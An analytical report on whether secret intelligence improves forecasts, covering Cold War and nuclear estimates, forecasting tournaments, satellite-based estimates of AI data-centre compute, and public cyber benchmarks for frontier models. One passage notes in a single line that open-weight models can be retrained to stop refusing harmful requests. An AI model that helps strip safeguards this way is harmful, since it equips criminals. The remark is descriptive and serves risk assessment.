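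Much of the information analysts needed was public. Supporters of Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, were passing round cassettes of his sermons, and strikes and demonstrations took place openly. Analysts mostly discounted these signs because they assumed that the shah would use force if he were in real danger. When he did not, they took his restraint to mean that he felt safe. The assumption that he would use force was load-bearing, in the sense used earlier, and very hard to disprove before it was too late.

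One secret that might have helped was the shah's cancer, which his French doctors knew about and Washington did not. Had Washington known, it would have had reason to doubt that he would act decisively. It still would not have known whether his soldiers would keep obeying orders or how many people would join the next march, which were mysteries in Nye's sense.

### Nuclear programmes and the memory of past mistakes

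Cullen Nutt's *Proof of the Bomb* (2019) is closer to a systematic study than these single cases. According to Bakich (2019, *Article Review 119*), it compares American and Israeli judgements about suspected nuclear programmes in Libya and Syria. The CIA concluded in the late 1990s that Syria was not seeking nuclear weapons, and it kept that view while watching the construction of a mysterious building near the Euphrates. In 2007, Israel's Mossad supplied photographs from inside the building that showed Syrian and North Korean scientists at a nuclear reactor. The CIA changed its judgement, but its officials still had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme.

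Until those photographs arrived, the two countries had very similar information. Nutt attributes their different readings of it to their most recent failures. The CIA had just raised a false alarm over Iraq and wanted a great deal of proof, while Israel wanted less because it had just missed Libya's programme. Their positions had been reversed over Libya. The CIA, which had failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001, correctly linked Libya's programme to the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan on incomplete evidence, while Israel dismissed the idea that one man could supply a country with nuclear technology.

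The same secret can change one agency's estimate and leave another's unchanged. Bakich doubts that past failures fully explain this difference. If they did, the attacks of September 2001 should have made US analysts quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the analysts were sceptical. He quotes Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the intelligence failures over Iran and Iraq, as finding that terrorism specialists were readier to see such links than regional specialists. The two groups worked for the same government but had different background beliefs.

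In another nuclear case, according to the journalist Gareth Porter, the first draft of a 2007 estimate repeated the view that Iran had an active weapons programme. The CIA then unexpectedly obtained private communications between suspected weapons specialists, and the final version concluded that Iran had halted the programme in 2003. The new judgement was probably closer to the truth, since the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran's coordinated weapons effort took place before the end of 2003.

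Nutt's article compares a few cases in depth but gives no rate, and there seems to be no published count of how often clandestine reports have changed estimates.

### Where the percentages come from

When people who write about intelligence quote numbers, they usually say that 80, 90 or 95% of it comes from open sources. One of these figures goes back to a 1951 exercise, which Kent describes as an insider in *The Yale Report*. The CIA's estimators wanted to write about Soviet intentions, which depended in part on what Moscow knew of American strength, so they paid a group at Yale University to find out how much a foreign power could learn about US forces from published material alone.

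William Dunham, a historian, supervised the work and recruited 15 people, including chemists, classicists and physicists. They wrote 627 pages in ten weeks. The report gave the location of some 251 army units, the structure of divisions fighting in Korea, and the performance of naval and air force planes. It correctly identified the Navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, a fact the Navy had classified as secret.

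The team was less accurate about the most closely guarded number, the size of the atomic stockpile. It estimated 600 to 2,400 bombs and favoured about 1,500. US government figures declassified since then put the stockpile at 438 in 1951, below the bottom of the range. A companion study on how Moscow would judge American intentions disappointed the CIA, although its authors had the Yale report.

Kent skimmed the conclusions and told his director that the report was "probably about 90 percent correct". Within weeks, President Truman told journalists that the survey had found 95% of "our secret information" in newspapers and magazines. Truman had turned Kent's guess about the report's accuracy into a claim about how many of the country's secrets had got out. American officials had released nearly all of the material themselves.

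Later figures measure different things from the earlier ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT)* attributes the 80% figure to Kent and a 90% figure to Samuel Wilson, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both were personal estimates. Mercado cites surveys with results ranging from 35 to 95%.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it is a share of |
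|---|---|---|
| 90% | Kent, 1951 | The Yale report's contents that were correct |
| 95% | Truman, 1951 | US secrets that the press had already published |
| 80% | Attributed to Kent | Information policymakers need in peacetime that is public |
| 90% | Attributed to Wilson | Intelligence that comes from open sources |
| 35–95% | Surveys that Mercado cites | Intelligence used in government that comes from open sources |

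Even an accurate figure for the share of information that came from secret sources would not show how much those sources changed estimates. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain factory makes missiles. Nineteen newspaper articles describe its managers and its football team. Each article is equally likely to appear whatever the factory makes, so the probability stays at 20%. Then a spy delivers a photograph that is 36 times as likely if the factory makes missiles as if it doesn't, and the probability rises to 90%. Open sources supplied 95% of the items, but the photograph caused the whole change. If it had shown only the factory gate, the probability would have stayed at 20% even though the secret share was still 5%.

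The example slightly undervalues newspapers, because the spy may have learned from one of the articles which factory to visit, and a count of items would not capture that.

### The dispute over open sources

Mercado, a CIA analyst when he wrote, thought that policymakers and intelligence officers were too impressed by secrets. In his view, open sources are usually faster and cheaper, and officials can share them freely. A foreign magazine that costs $100 a year may print photographs of the inside of a weapons factory, while a satellite that cost billions can photograph only the roof. Supposed secrets can also turn out to be public material. In one of his examples, Chinese agents sold CIA officers supposed inside information that they had taken from provincial newspapers and embellished.

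He also argued that readers can judge an open source more easily. A CIA analyst who reads that a report comes from a "reliable source" will probably never learn whether that source is the defence minister or someone far less well placed. He wrote that the agencies were spending roughly 1% of their budget on open sources and suggested doubling it, though he accepted that such sources may not reveal where the next bomb will explode.

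His opponents mostly defend secret reporting because it reveals an adversary's plans. The Congressional Research Service describes a school of thought that open material gives useful context but rarely shows an adversary's intentions, which policymakers most want to know. A director of central intelligence reportedly said in 2005, "I only have money to pay for secrets." Others take a middle position and want analysts to begin with open sources, so that agencies can reserve spies and satellites for what is hidden.

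Commercial satellites photographed Russia's military build-up for months before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and anyone could follow it online. A group of intelligence scholars argued that the war showed, more than any event in fifty years, that success in intelligence no longer depended on secrecy. Rovner (2022) replied in *Intelligence and War* that the public evidence had not settled what Russia would do. Some observers expected a full invasion, and others a limited attack or a bluff. French intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would do Russia so much harm that it would choose another course.

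Cabell had described this difficulty in his 1961 memorandum to Kennedy. He did not expect troop movements to prove an intention to attack, except perhaps late in a crisis, because most of them would also fit an intention to deter or defend.

NATO briefings reportedly changed the doubters' minds shortly before the invasion. Rovner infers that the briefings contained secret evidence about Russian plans, perhaps from intercepted communications, because the allies already knew about the troops. The inference is reasonable but unconfirmed, because the briefings are still secret. He also notes that President Biden already distrusted Vladimir Putin, so his administration's readiness to believe the warnings is weak evidence that secret intelligence persuaded it.

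### Testing the pattern: things and intentions

The cases suggest that secret information helps most with counting hidden things and least with judging intentions, though some cases fit this pattern better than others.

| Question | State of the answer at the time | Effect of secret reporting |
|---|---|---|
| How many ICBM launchers did the Soviet Union have in 1961? | Existed and was hidden | Large, towards the truth |
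| Were there Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962? | Existed and was hidden | Large, towards the truth |
| Did Iraq have mobile weapons laboratories in 2002? | Existed and was hidden | Large, away from the truth |
| Would the shah fall? | Depended on many people's choices | Small |
| Was Syria building a reactor? | Existed and was hidden | Large, towards the truth |
| Would Russia invade Ukraine? | Probably existed as a plan | Probably large for doubtful allies, towards the truth |

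Iraq shows that the reliability of a secret source mattered at least as much as whether the source reported on something hidden and countable. In 1961 and 1962, analysts could examine the photographs themselves and compare them with others, but in 2002 they had the word of a man they could not question.

Ukraine is an exception in the other direction, because an invasion plan is an intention. But once a leader has made up his mind and told his generals, his intention is a secret that agencies can discover. Estimates are harder when nobody has decided yet, or when the result depends on what thousands of people do. US agencies foresaw the invasion of Ukraine, for example, but underestimated the defence, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate in March 2022 that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight.

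Soviet missile forecasts after 1961 test the rule within a single subject. The satellites that improved the count also improved the short-range forecast. In June 1961, analysts expected 150 to 300 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. In September they reduced this to 75 to 125, and a later estimate, published by the State Department, put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963. Launch sites take a long time to build, so much of what analysts would count in 1963 was already under construction in 1961.

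Longer forecasts went wrong. In 1964 the agencies judged that Moscow did not aim to match the United States in numbers, and they expected it to have "some hundreds of launchers" by the end of the decade (CIA, 1964). The Soviet arsenal then grew unexpectedly, which made the estimates a source of concern within the government, according to the Wilson Center. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBM launchers, exceeding the US total. Satellites could photograph a silo as soon as digging started, but they could not reveal decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made. Analysts had anticipated this problem in 1961, when they judged that Soviet leaders had probably not settled their own goals for the later 1960s.

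The agencies' own reviews are better evidence than a handful of famous cases. *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio 2016) describes nearly 150 "validity studies" between 1955 and 1962, in which the agencies compared old estimates with later events. Kent recalled doing better on measurable things, such as economic growth or when a new weapon would enter service, than on less tangible ones. A study of estimates on the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1957 listed three truly serious errors, all political. The agencies had failed to foresee the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe, Soviet intervention in the Middle East, and how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death. The study attributed these errors to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change.

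This only partly supports the rule, because the reviewers did not separate secret from public evidence, and measurable things may be easier to estimate from any source. The Yale team also estimated numbers well without secret information, as long as nobody was trying hard to hide those numbers.

Good secret evidence about a number also does not always change the official estimate. During the Vietnam War, CIA analysts used captured documents and prisoner interrogations to challenge the military's optimistic estimate of enemy strength. Rovner recounts that the White House forced the CIA to back down because the military's lower figure suited its public case for the war.

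### The cases that historians can see

None of this shows how often secret reporting changed estimates, because the known cases are a poor sample. Governments choose what to declassify, and they have reason to withhold successes that would expose a source still in use. Conspicuous failures attract official inquiries, which is why so much is known about Iraq. A secret report that confirmed what everyone already thought rarely becomes a case study. The validity studies covered more than 200 estimates from a few years, while historians keep returning to the same few estimates. Secret reports therefore probably change estimates less often than the famous cases suggest. When they do, the change may be for the better more or less often than those cases suggest.

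Declassified documents can also be incomplete. The published version of the September 1961 estimate still has gaps in the paragraph that explains why the analysts changed their minds. Other papers show that satellite photographs played a large part, but readers cannot tell from the estimate alone how much each source contributed.

Some difficulties would remain even with access to every file. Smith, who had been Kent's deputy and had led some of the reviews, tried in 1969 to explain in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* why he could never give a good answer when people asked how accurate the estimates were. As Marchio summarises the argument, there were about 25,000 judgements to check, many of them conditional or vague, and many so easy that getting them right proved little. Some forecasts also affected the events they predicted. For example, the agencies had expected Brazil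 to move further left, but it took a moderate course, partly because the United States decided to give it substantial economic aid.

To measure how secret information alone affects accuracy, researchers would have to ask people with and without access to it the same precise questions, then score their answers once the outcomes were known. Forecasting tournaments have come close to doing this.

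## Whether people with secret access forecast better

No published study has tested the best-known claim from those tournaments, that amateurs with only public information forecast world events 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secrets. Researchers compared two ways of combining many people's forecasts, one of which used forecasts from analysts with secret access, but so much else differed that the value of the secrets is still uncertain.

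### Where the 30% came from

An unnamed participant in a forecasting project said its top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepted messages. David Ignatius reported this in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a Washington Post column of 1 November 2013 in which he accused the US National Security Agency of collecting data without limit. Philip Tetlock, the professor who led the project, also said that too much information can overwhelm analysts and make their forecasts worse.

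This was the Good Judgment Project, one of several research teams in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, ran from 2010 to 2015. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), the project won by training its forecasters, putting them in teams and giving more weight to the forecasts of the most skilled. Each year it named its top 2% "superforecasters".

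The analysts used a separate system, a prediction market that opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded shares in events, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. For example, if a share pays 1 point when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon, a price of 0.60 points implies about a 60% chance of a test. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the market's funding ran out in 2020.

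Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the two systems on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, note that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote. He may have seen figures from the previous year, but they don't know whether he did.

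People mistook 30% and 34.7% for the same finding because the numbers are so close. Even a 2017 article by Tetlock and others from the project reported that superforecasters had beaten analysts by roughly 30%. The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Oliver pointed this out in 2022 to the reviewers of this research, who then corrected their summary. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also admit to imprecise wording on their company's website. They have no data on whether any single superforecaster was more accurate than any single analyst.

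### What "34.7% more accurate" means

The tournament used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that two countries will sign a treaty at 80%, and so the chance that they won't at 20%. If they sign, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If they don't, it is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time will average

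0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32

That was roughly the middle of the field in this tournament, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

Goldstein and colleagues scored the forecasts for each day a question was open and then averaged the scores. The Good Judgment method got about 0.15 and the market about 0.23, which is where the difference of roughly a third comes from. A forecaster whose stated confidence always matched their success rate would average 0.23 by being about 87% sure each time and 0.15 by being about 92% sure, so the difference does not mean a third more correct answers.

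Daily averaging also has a flaw that may have helped the outsiders. If a question asks whether a coup will happen by December and one happens in the first week, the question closes and the average covers only that week. If no coup happens, months of later forecasts dilute any early mistake. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected scores by exaggerating the chance of such events. The Good Judgment Project rewarded its poll forecasters by this rule, so they had a reason to adapt to it, while traders in the analysts' market earned points under a different rule.

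### Why the comparison does not isolate secrets

Goldstein's study also included simpler ways of combining the outsiders' forecasts. The consultancy Arb reviewed the results in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Yagudin and Arb, 2022), which gives a much less dramatic picture.

| Outsiders' forecasts, by method | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best formula, applied to a poll | 34.7% better |
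| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

The project gave none of the outsiders access to secret information, so such access cannot explain why the rows differ. The winning formula took forecasters' latest probabilities, weighted them by each forecaster's past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 100%.

Pushing the average forecast further from 50% makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, find separate pieces of evidence and each reach 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and reach about 84%. The formula can recover some of the knowledge spread across a crowd, even if all of it is public. Nobody has published a test of the formula on a poll of analysts with secret access.

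Goldstein and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how well each method had done, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is. This probably made little difference, since several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the formula.

The market format may not have been the main problem either. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a later analysis of tournament data, found that markets and polls were statistically tied and that small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds. In the tournament's fourth year, the Good Judgment Project also ran a market only for superforecasters, and that market's accuracy did not differ significantly from the formula's. Who takes part, and how much weight the best forecasters get, seems to matter more than whether they trade or answer a poll.

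The analysts' market was also thin. Its participants averaged about 44 forecasts each over ten years, and only several hundred took part regularly. A wrong price can last in a thin market because few people are there to correct it. Adding participants is hard because only people with clearance can join.

In reply to the Arb review, a co-author of a white paper on government forecasting raised another difficulty, which is that intelligence analysts are specialists but the questions covered the whole world. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble. But participants chose their own questions, so they may have stayed within their fields, or they may have treated the market as a game. Outsiders can't check because much of the information is classified. According to Oliver, Goldstein and colleagues themselves suggested differences in pay and a tendency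 to overrate secret information as possible explanations.

The two groups had at least one member in common. NonProphets (2019), a forecasting podcast, introduced Marc Koehler, the former diplomat who later co-wrote Good Judgment's correction, as having been the top forecaster on the classified market and the superforecasters' market at the same time. His record is only one case, but it suggests that forecasting skill carries over from one setting to the other.

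The rough tie between the two markets is still informative, because analysts could read secret reports as well as everything the outsiders could. On these questions, the secret reports either helped little or helped just enough to offset the analysts' other disadvantages. An open tournament also needs questions that public reporting can eventually answer. This excludes some of the questions on which secret evidence had its largest effects, such as how many missile launchers the Soviet Union was hiding in 1961.

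### The market against the agencies' own reports

Samotin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner as evidence that the analysts' market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports. Both the traders and the people who wrote the reports had secret access, so the study compares forecasting methods rather than forecasts made with and without secret information.

Intelligence reports rarely state probabilities as numbers. They use phrases such as "more at risk" of violence or "cannot rule out" a clash. Stastny and Lehner took 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014 and turned statements in them into 99 questions, most of them precisely worded. Participants in a prediction market forecast the answers. Five experienced analysts gave their own probability for a question, read the report, and then wrote down the probability they thought it implied and a version updated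 for events since publication.

| Forecast | Average distance from the outcome |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.302 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.371 |
| Report, as read in the light of later events | 0.394 |
| Report, as readers understood it | 0.416 |

On average, the market's forecasts gave about a 70% probability to what happened, and the reports' gave about 58%. The market had newer information because its questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But its advantage was smaller after long delays, when newer information should have helped most, and it also beat the readings of the reports that included later events. Both sets of forecasts overestimated how likely events were to happen. Readers thought the reports gave 24 events a 60–80% chance, and only 8 of those happened.

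David Mandel, who studies intelligence analysis, argued in 2019 that the study had not really measured the accuracy of the reports. Readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with their interpretations of the reports (1 would be a perfect match). The five readers' average accuracy at forecasting correlated at 0.98 with their average accuracy at interpreting the reports. A report could therefore look accurate or inaccurate depending on who read it. Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy from the market's, although each reader worked alone. If he is right, the study gives little reason to credit the wisdom of crowds for the market's accuracy.

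Mandel's finding is surprising given the table, where readers look clearly worse than the market. But the table shows simple distances between forecast and outcome, which reward exaggeration, while Mandel used Brier scores, which do not. Someone who is 70% sure can expect an average distance of 0.42 by saying 70%, but only 0.30 by saying 100%.

Lehner and Stastny replied that forecasts of the same event will be correlated anyway. If someone guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies the figures from a weather website, the two lists will match fairly well even if the copying is unbiased. They compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have biased that reader. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. They estimated that bias explained very roughly 12% of the variation.

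The reply makes severe bias less likely, but the reports' real accuracy is still in doubt. For 83 of the questions, at least two people read the report, and in 22 of these cases their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. Lehner and Stastny say they measured reports as readers understood them, which is a fair test of their usefulness but cannot distinguish a bad forecast from an unclear one. They also don't answer Mandel's point that single analysts did about as well as the market.

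One result in the study comes closer to measuring the value of secret material. Readers made forecasts before and after reading these restricted reports. Their accuracy improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those moves were in the right direction, so the evidence in the reports may have been more useful than the reports' forecasts. But the readers already had access to secret reporting, and some of the reports were months old when they read them.

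### An experiment on access alone

To isolate the effect of secret access, researchers could randomly split analysts with security clearance into two groups. Both would get the same training, time, public sources and questions, but only one would get the secret reports. Everyone would give numerical probabilities, and the researchers would combine each group's answers with the same formula. Random assignment matters because people with clearance may differ from outsiders in skill and experience as well as access.

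The analysts would have to work on countries they had not covered before, or the group without secret access would remember secrets from earlier work. But a specialist may get more from a secret report than a newcomer does, so researchers could add a second test. Specialists would forecast before and after reading a secret document, while others would do the same with a public document of the same length. Without this comparison, researchers might mistake the effect of extra time spent thinking about the question for the effect of the secret.

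The experiment would need many questions. Suppose secret access improves the average Brier score by 0.02, and the gap between the groups varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Researchers would need about 440 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. With 139 questions, they could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 0.036. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why a few famous successes or failures cannot establish whether secret access improves forecasts. The questions should also cover both secrets and mysteries, in Nye's sense.

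Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that the US government set up both a classified and an unclassified forecasting platform. Posting the same questions on both would help test whether secret access improves forecasts, but the test would also have to assign people randomly to one platform or the other.

### Company leaders and outsiders on AI

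Company leaders and outside forecasters in frontier AI can be compared in the same way, though more roughly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

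Some of the outsiders' misses were large. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion that July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

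Outsiders were wrong about some things, but most forecasters on the panel correctly expected no large effect from AI on GDP or employment by now.

Inside knowledge could plausibly explain part of the leaders' better record. Seeing a finished model's test results should help with forecasts for the next few months, but much less with forecasts about models that nobody has trained yet.

Todd's account of his own mistakes points to a different cause, his misreading of public data. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also underrated how quickly small benchmark scores can grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

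People outside the companies also forecast faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months, an error similar to the company leaders'. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, so he was not a complete outsider, but he no longer had access to its unreleased models. The scenario was too slow on at least one measure, since by September 2026 the leading company was earning far more than the $38 billion a year forecast in the scenario.

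The leaders' record could come from optimism rather than secret information. They need to attract investors and staff, and predicting rapid progress helps with both. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will do well when progress is rapid. Todd's measures also tend to rise together, because the same improvements in models drive most of them, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there are measures. A period in which AI stalled would better test whether the leaders have useful secret information or are just optimistic.

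Their record also depends on which predictions are counted and how strictly they are judged. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that collects the "loudest" public predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and judged only one correct. Three of the four misses were predictions for 2025 by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the site picks bold claims and its judgements are open to dispute. It is still compatible with Todd's more generous verdict, because a prediction that comes true eight months late is a miss by the site's standard but only slightly optimistic by Todd's.

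The two groups also answered different questions. Panel members gave numbers for defined benchmarks and dates, while leaders often make looser statements in interviews and essays. Someone has to decide what a claim that AI agents will "join the workforce" means before scoring it. Mandel raised the same difficulty about intelligence reports.

Inside knowledge therefore probably gave company leaders some advantage over short periods, but Todd's comparison cannot show how much. A better test would be to ask company staff and outside researchers of similar expertise the same questions, all with numerical answers. Some questions would be about models the company had already trained, and others about progress two or three years ahead. If the staff did much better only on the first set, an assessor would have good reason to seek their forecasts before a release but much less reason to defer to them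 about the end of the decade.

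## What can be established about frontier AI from public evidence

Todd traced his worst forecasts to misreading public data, so an assessor has good reason to study that data carefully before requesting non-public information. Outsiders can measure some things about frontier AI fairly well, such as the size of a large data centre or the capabilities of a model they can use, and they can often estimate the margin of error.

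### From the roof of a data centre to its computing power

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The equipment that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used such photographs to compare Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the AI data centre with the most computing power (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

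The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye thought the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for how much power their computers can use:

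computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, floor area and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The result for the four buildings together is 286 megawatts.

Some of the racks are probably empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, which lowers the figure to about 216 megawatts. Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were running, and saw what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fans had moved as the satellite took the picture. One building showed no such signs, and without it the total is 170 megawatts.

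A photograph of a roof can't identify the chips inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with whatever it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip once servers and networking are included. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs like 0.76 of an H100, so

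105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000

The older chips bring Horinger's total to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as many. Most of this gap comes from power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, 5.6 times Horinger's 170. Colossus 2 also gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, which accounts for the rest.

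### How large the error is

Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, the site would have about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. The claim that Horinger has less than a tenth of that capacity could therefore be wrong, but one can conclude that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 without seeing Huawei's internal records.

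The cooling formula has done well in the few cases where Epoch AI could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, satellite images showed seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and the formula gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 megawatts. In other cases, Epoch AI could compare the formula's results only with reference values, such as estimates from the number of chips, and the results were 77% to 118% of those values. That range makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the formula to fit some of the same data. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that 80% of the formula's results are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

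Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power use at 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the mistake because no building of that size could use so much power, but a smaller error of the same kind might go unnoticed. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling at all, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Permits and company statements help in such cases. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

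National totals are harder to estimate than single sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares two estimates for the whole country. One writer counted chips, including smuggled ones and those rented abroad, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. The second writer already knew the first estimate and admitted to a lot of guessing, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If either total is roughly right, Horinger holds about 3% of China's computing power, so comparing it with Colossus 2 reveals little about the country as a whole.

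Public evidence can sometimes answer a question even when a relevant quantity is hidden. Nobody outside the trade knows how much high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, Huawei obtains by smuggling. But Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times China's usable domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. An assessor therefore doesn't need the smuggling figure to judge whether Huawei will catch up with Nvidia by then.

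### Testing models that anyone can use

Outsiders can test a released model by giving it tasks with known answers and counting how many it solves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on about fifteen such tests of hacking skill, and its appendix shows why two honestly reported scores may not be comparable.

The tests differ in size. Cybench has 40 tasks and ExploitGym has 898. If a model solves half the tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample of the skill, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points on Cybench and 3 on ExploitGym. Testers also count attempts differently. On one test, OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while most of the others allow a single attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would score 10% with one attempt per task and 72% with 12.

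Faulty or impossible tasks are also a problem. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its software flaws let an attacker run any code they like, as the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks, so a raw score of 50% became 77%.

A low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Someone with better tools or more attempts might get a higher score. Public tests are therefore better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't.

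Outsiders can test open-weight models more thoroughly because developers publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They can run a copy of the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, which shows what a criminal could do with it. The developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. Outsiders still may not know what data the model learned from.

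### Mythos Preview, a model the public could not test

Claude Mythos Preview was harder to judge because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected the model was overhyped and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate it. Two months after the launch, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find to assess whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

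Epoch AI's review treats finding a software flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs. It combined the exploitation test scores into one index and drew a trend line through the results of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

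Those intervals overlap slightly, and some people had argued that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Several tests were also too close to saturation to distinguish the models. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap, which makes the jump in exploitation convincing.

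AISI reported that the April version completed Cooling Tower, a difficult simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, when every other model had failed all ten. Epoch AI could not add the result to its index because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Some of the rise in recorded vulnerabilities may reflect greater effort, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for using its model and people were searching much harder than before.

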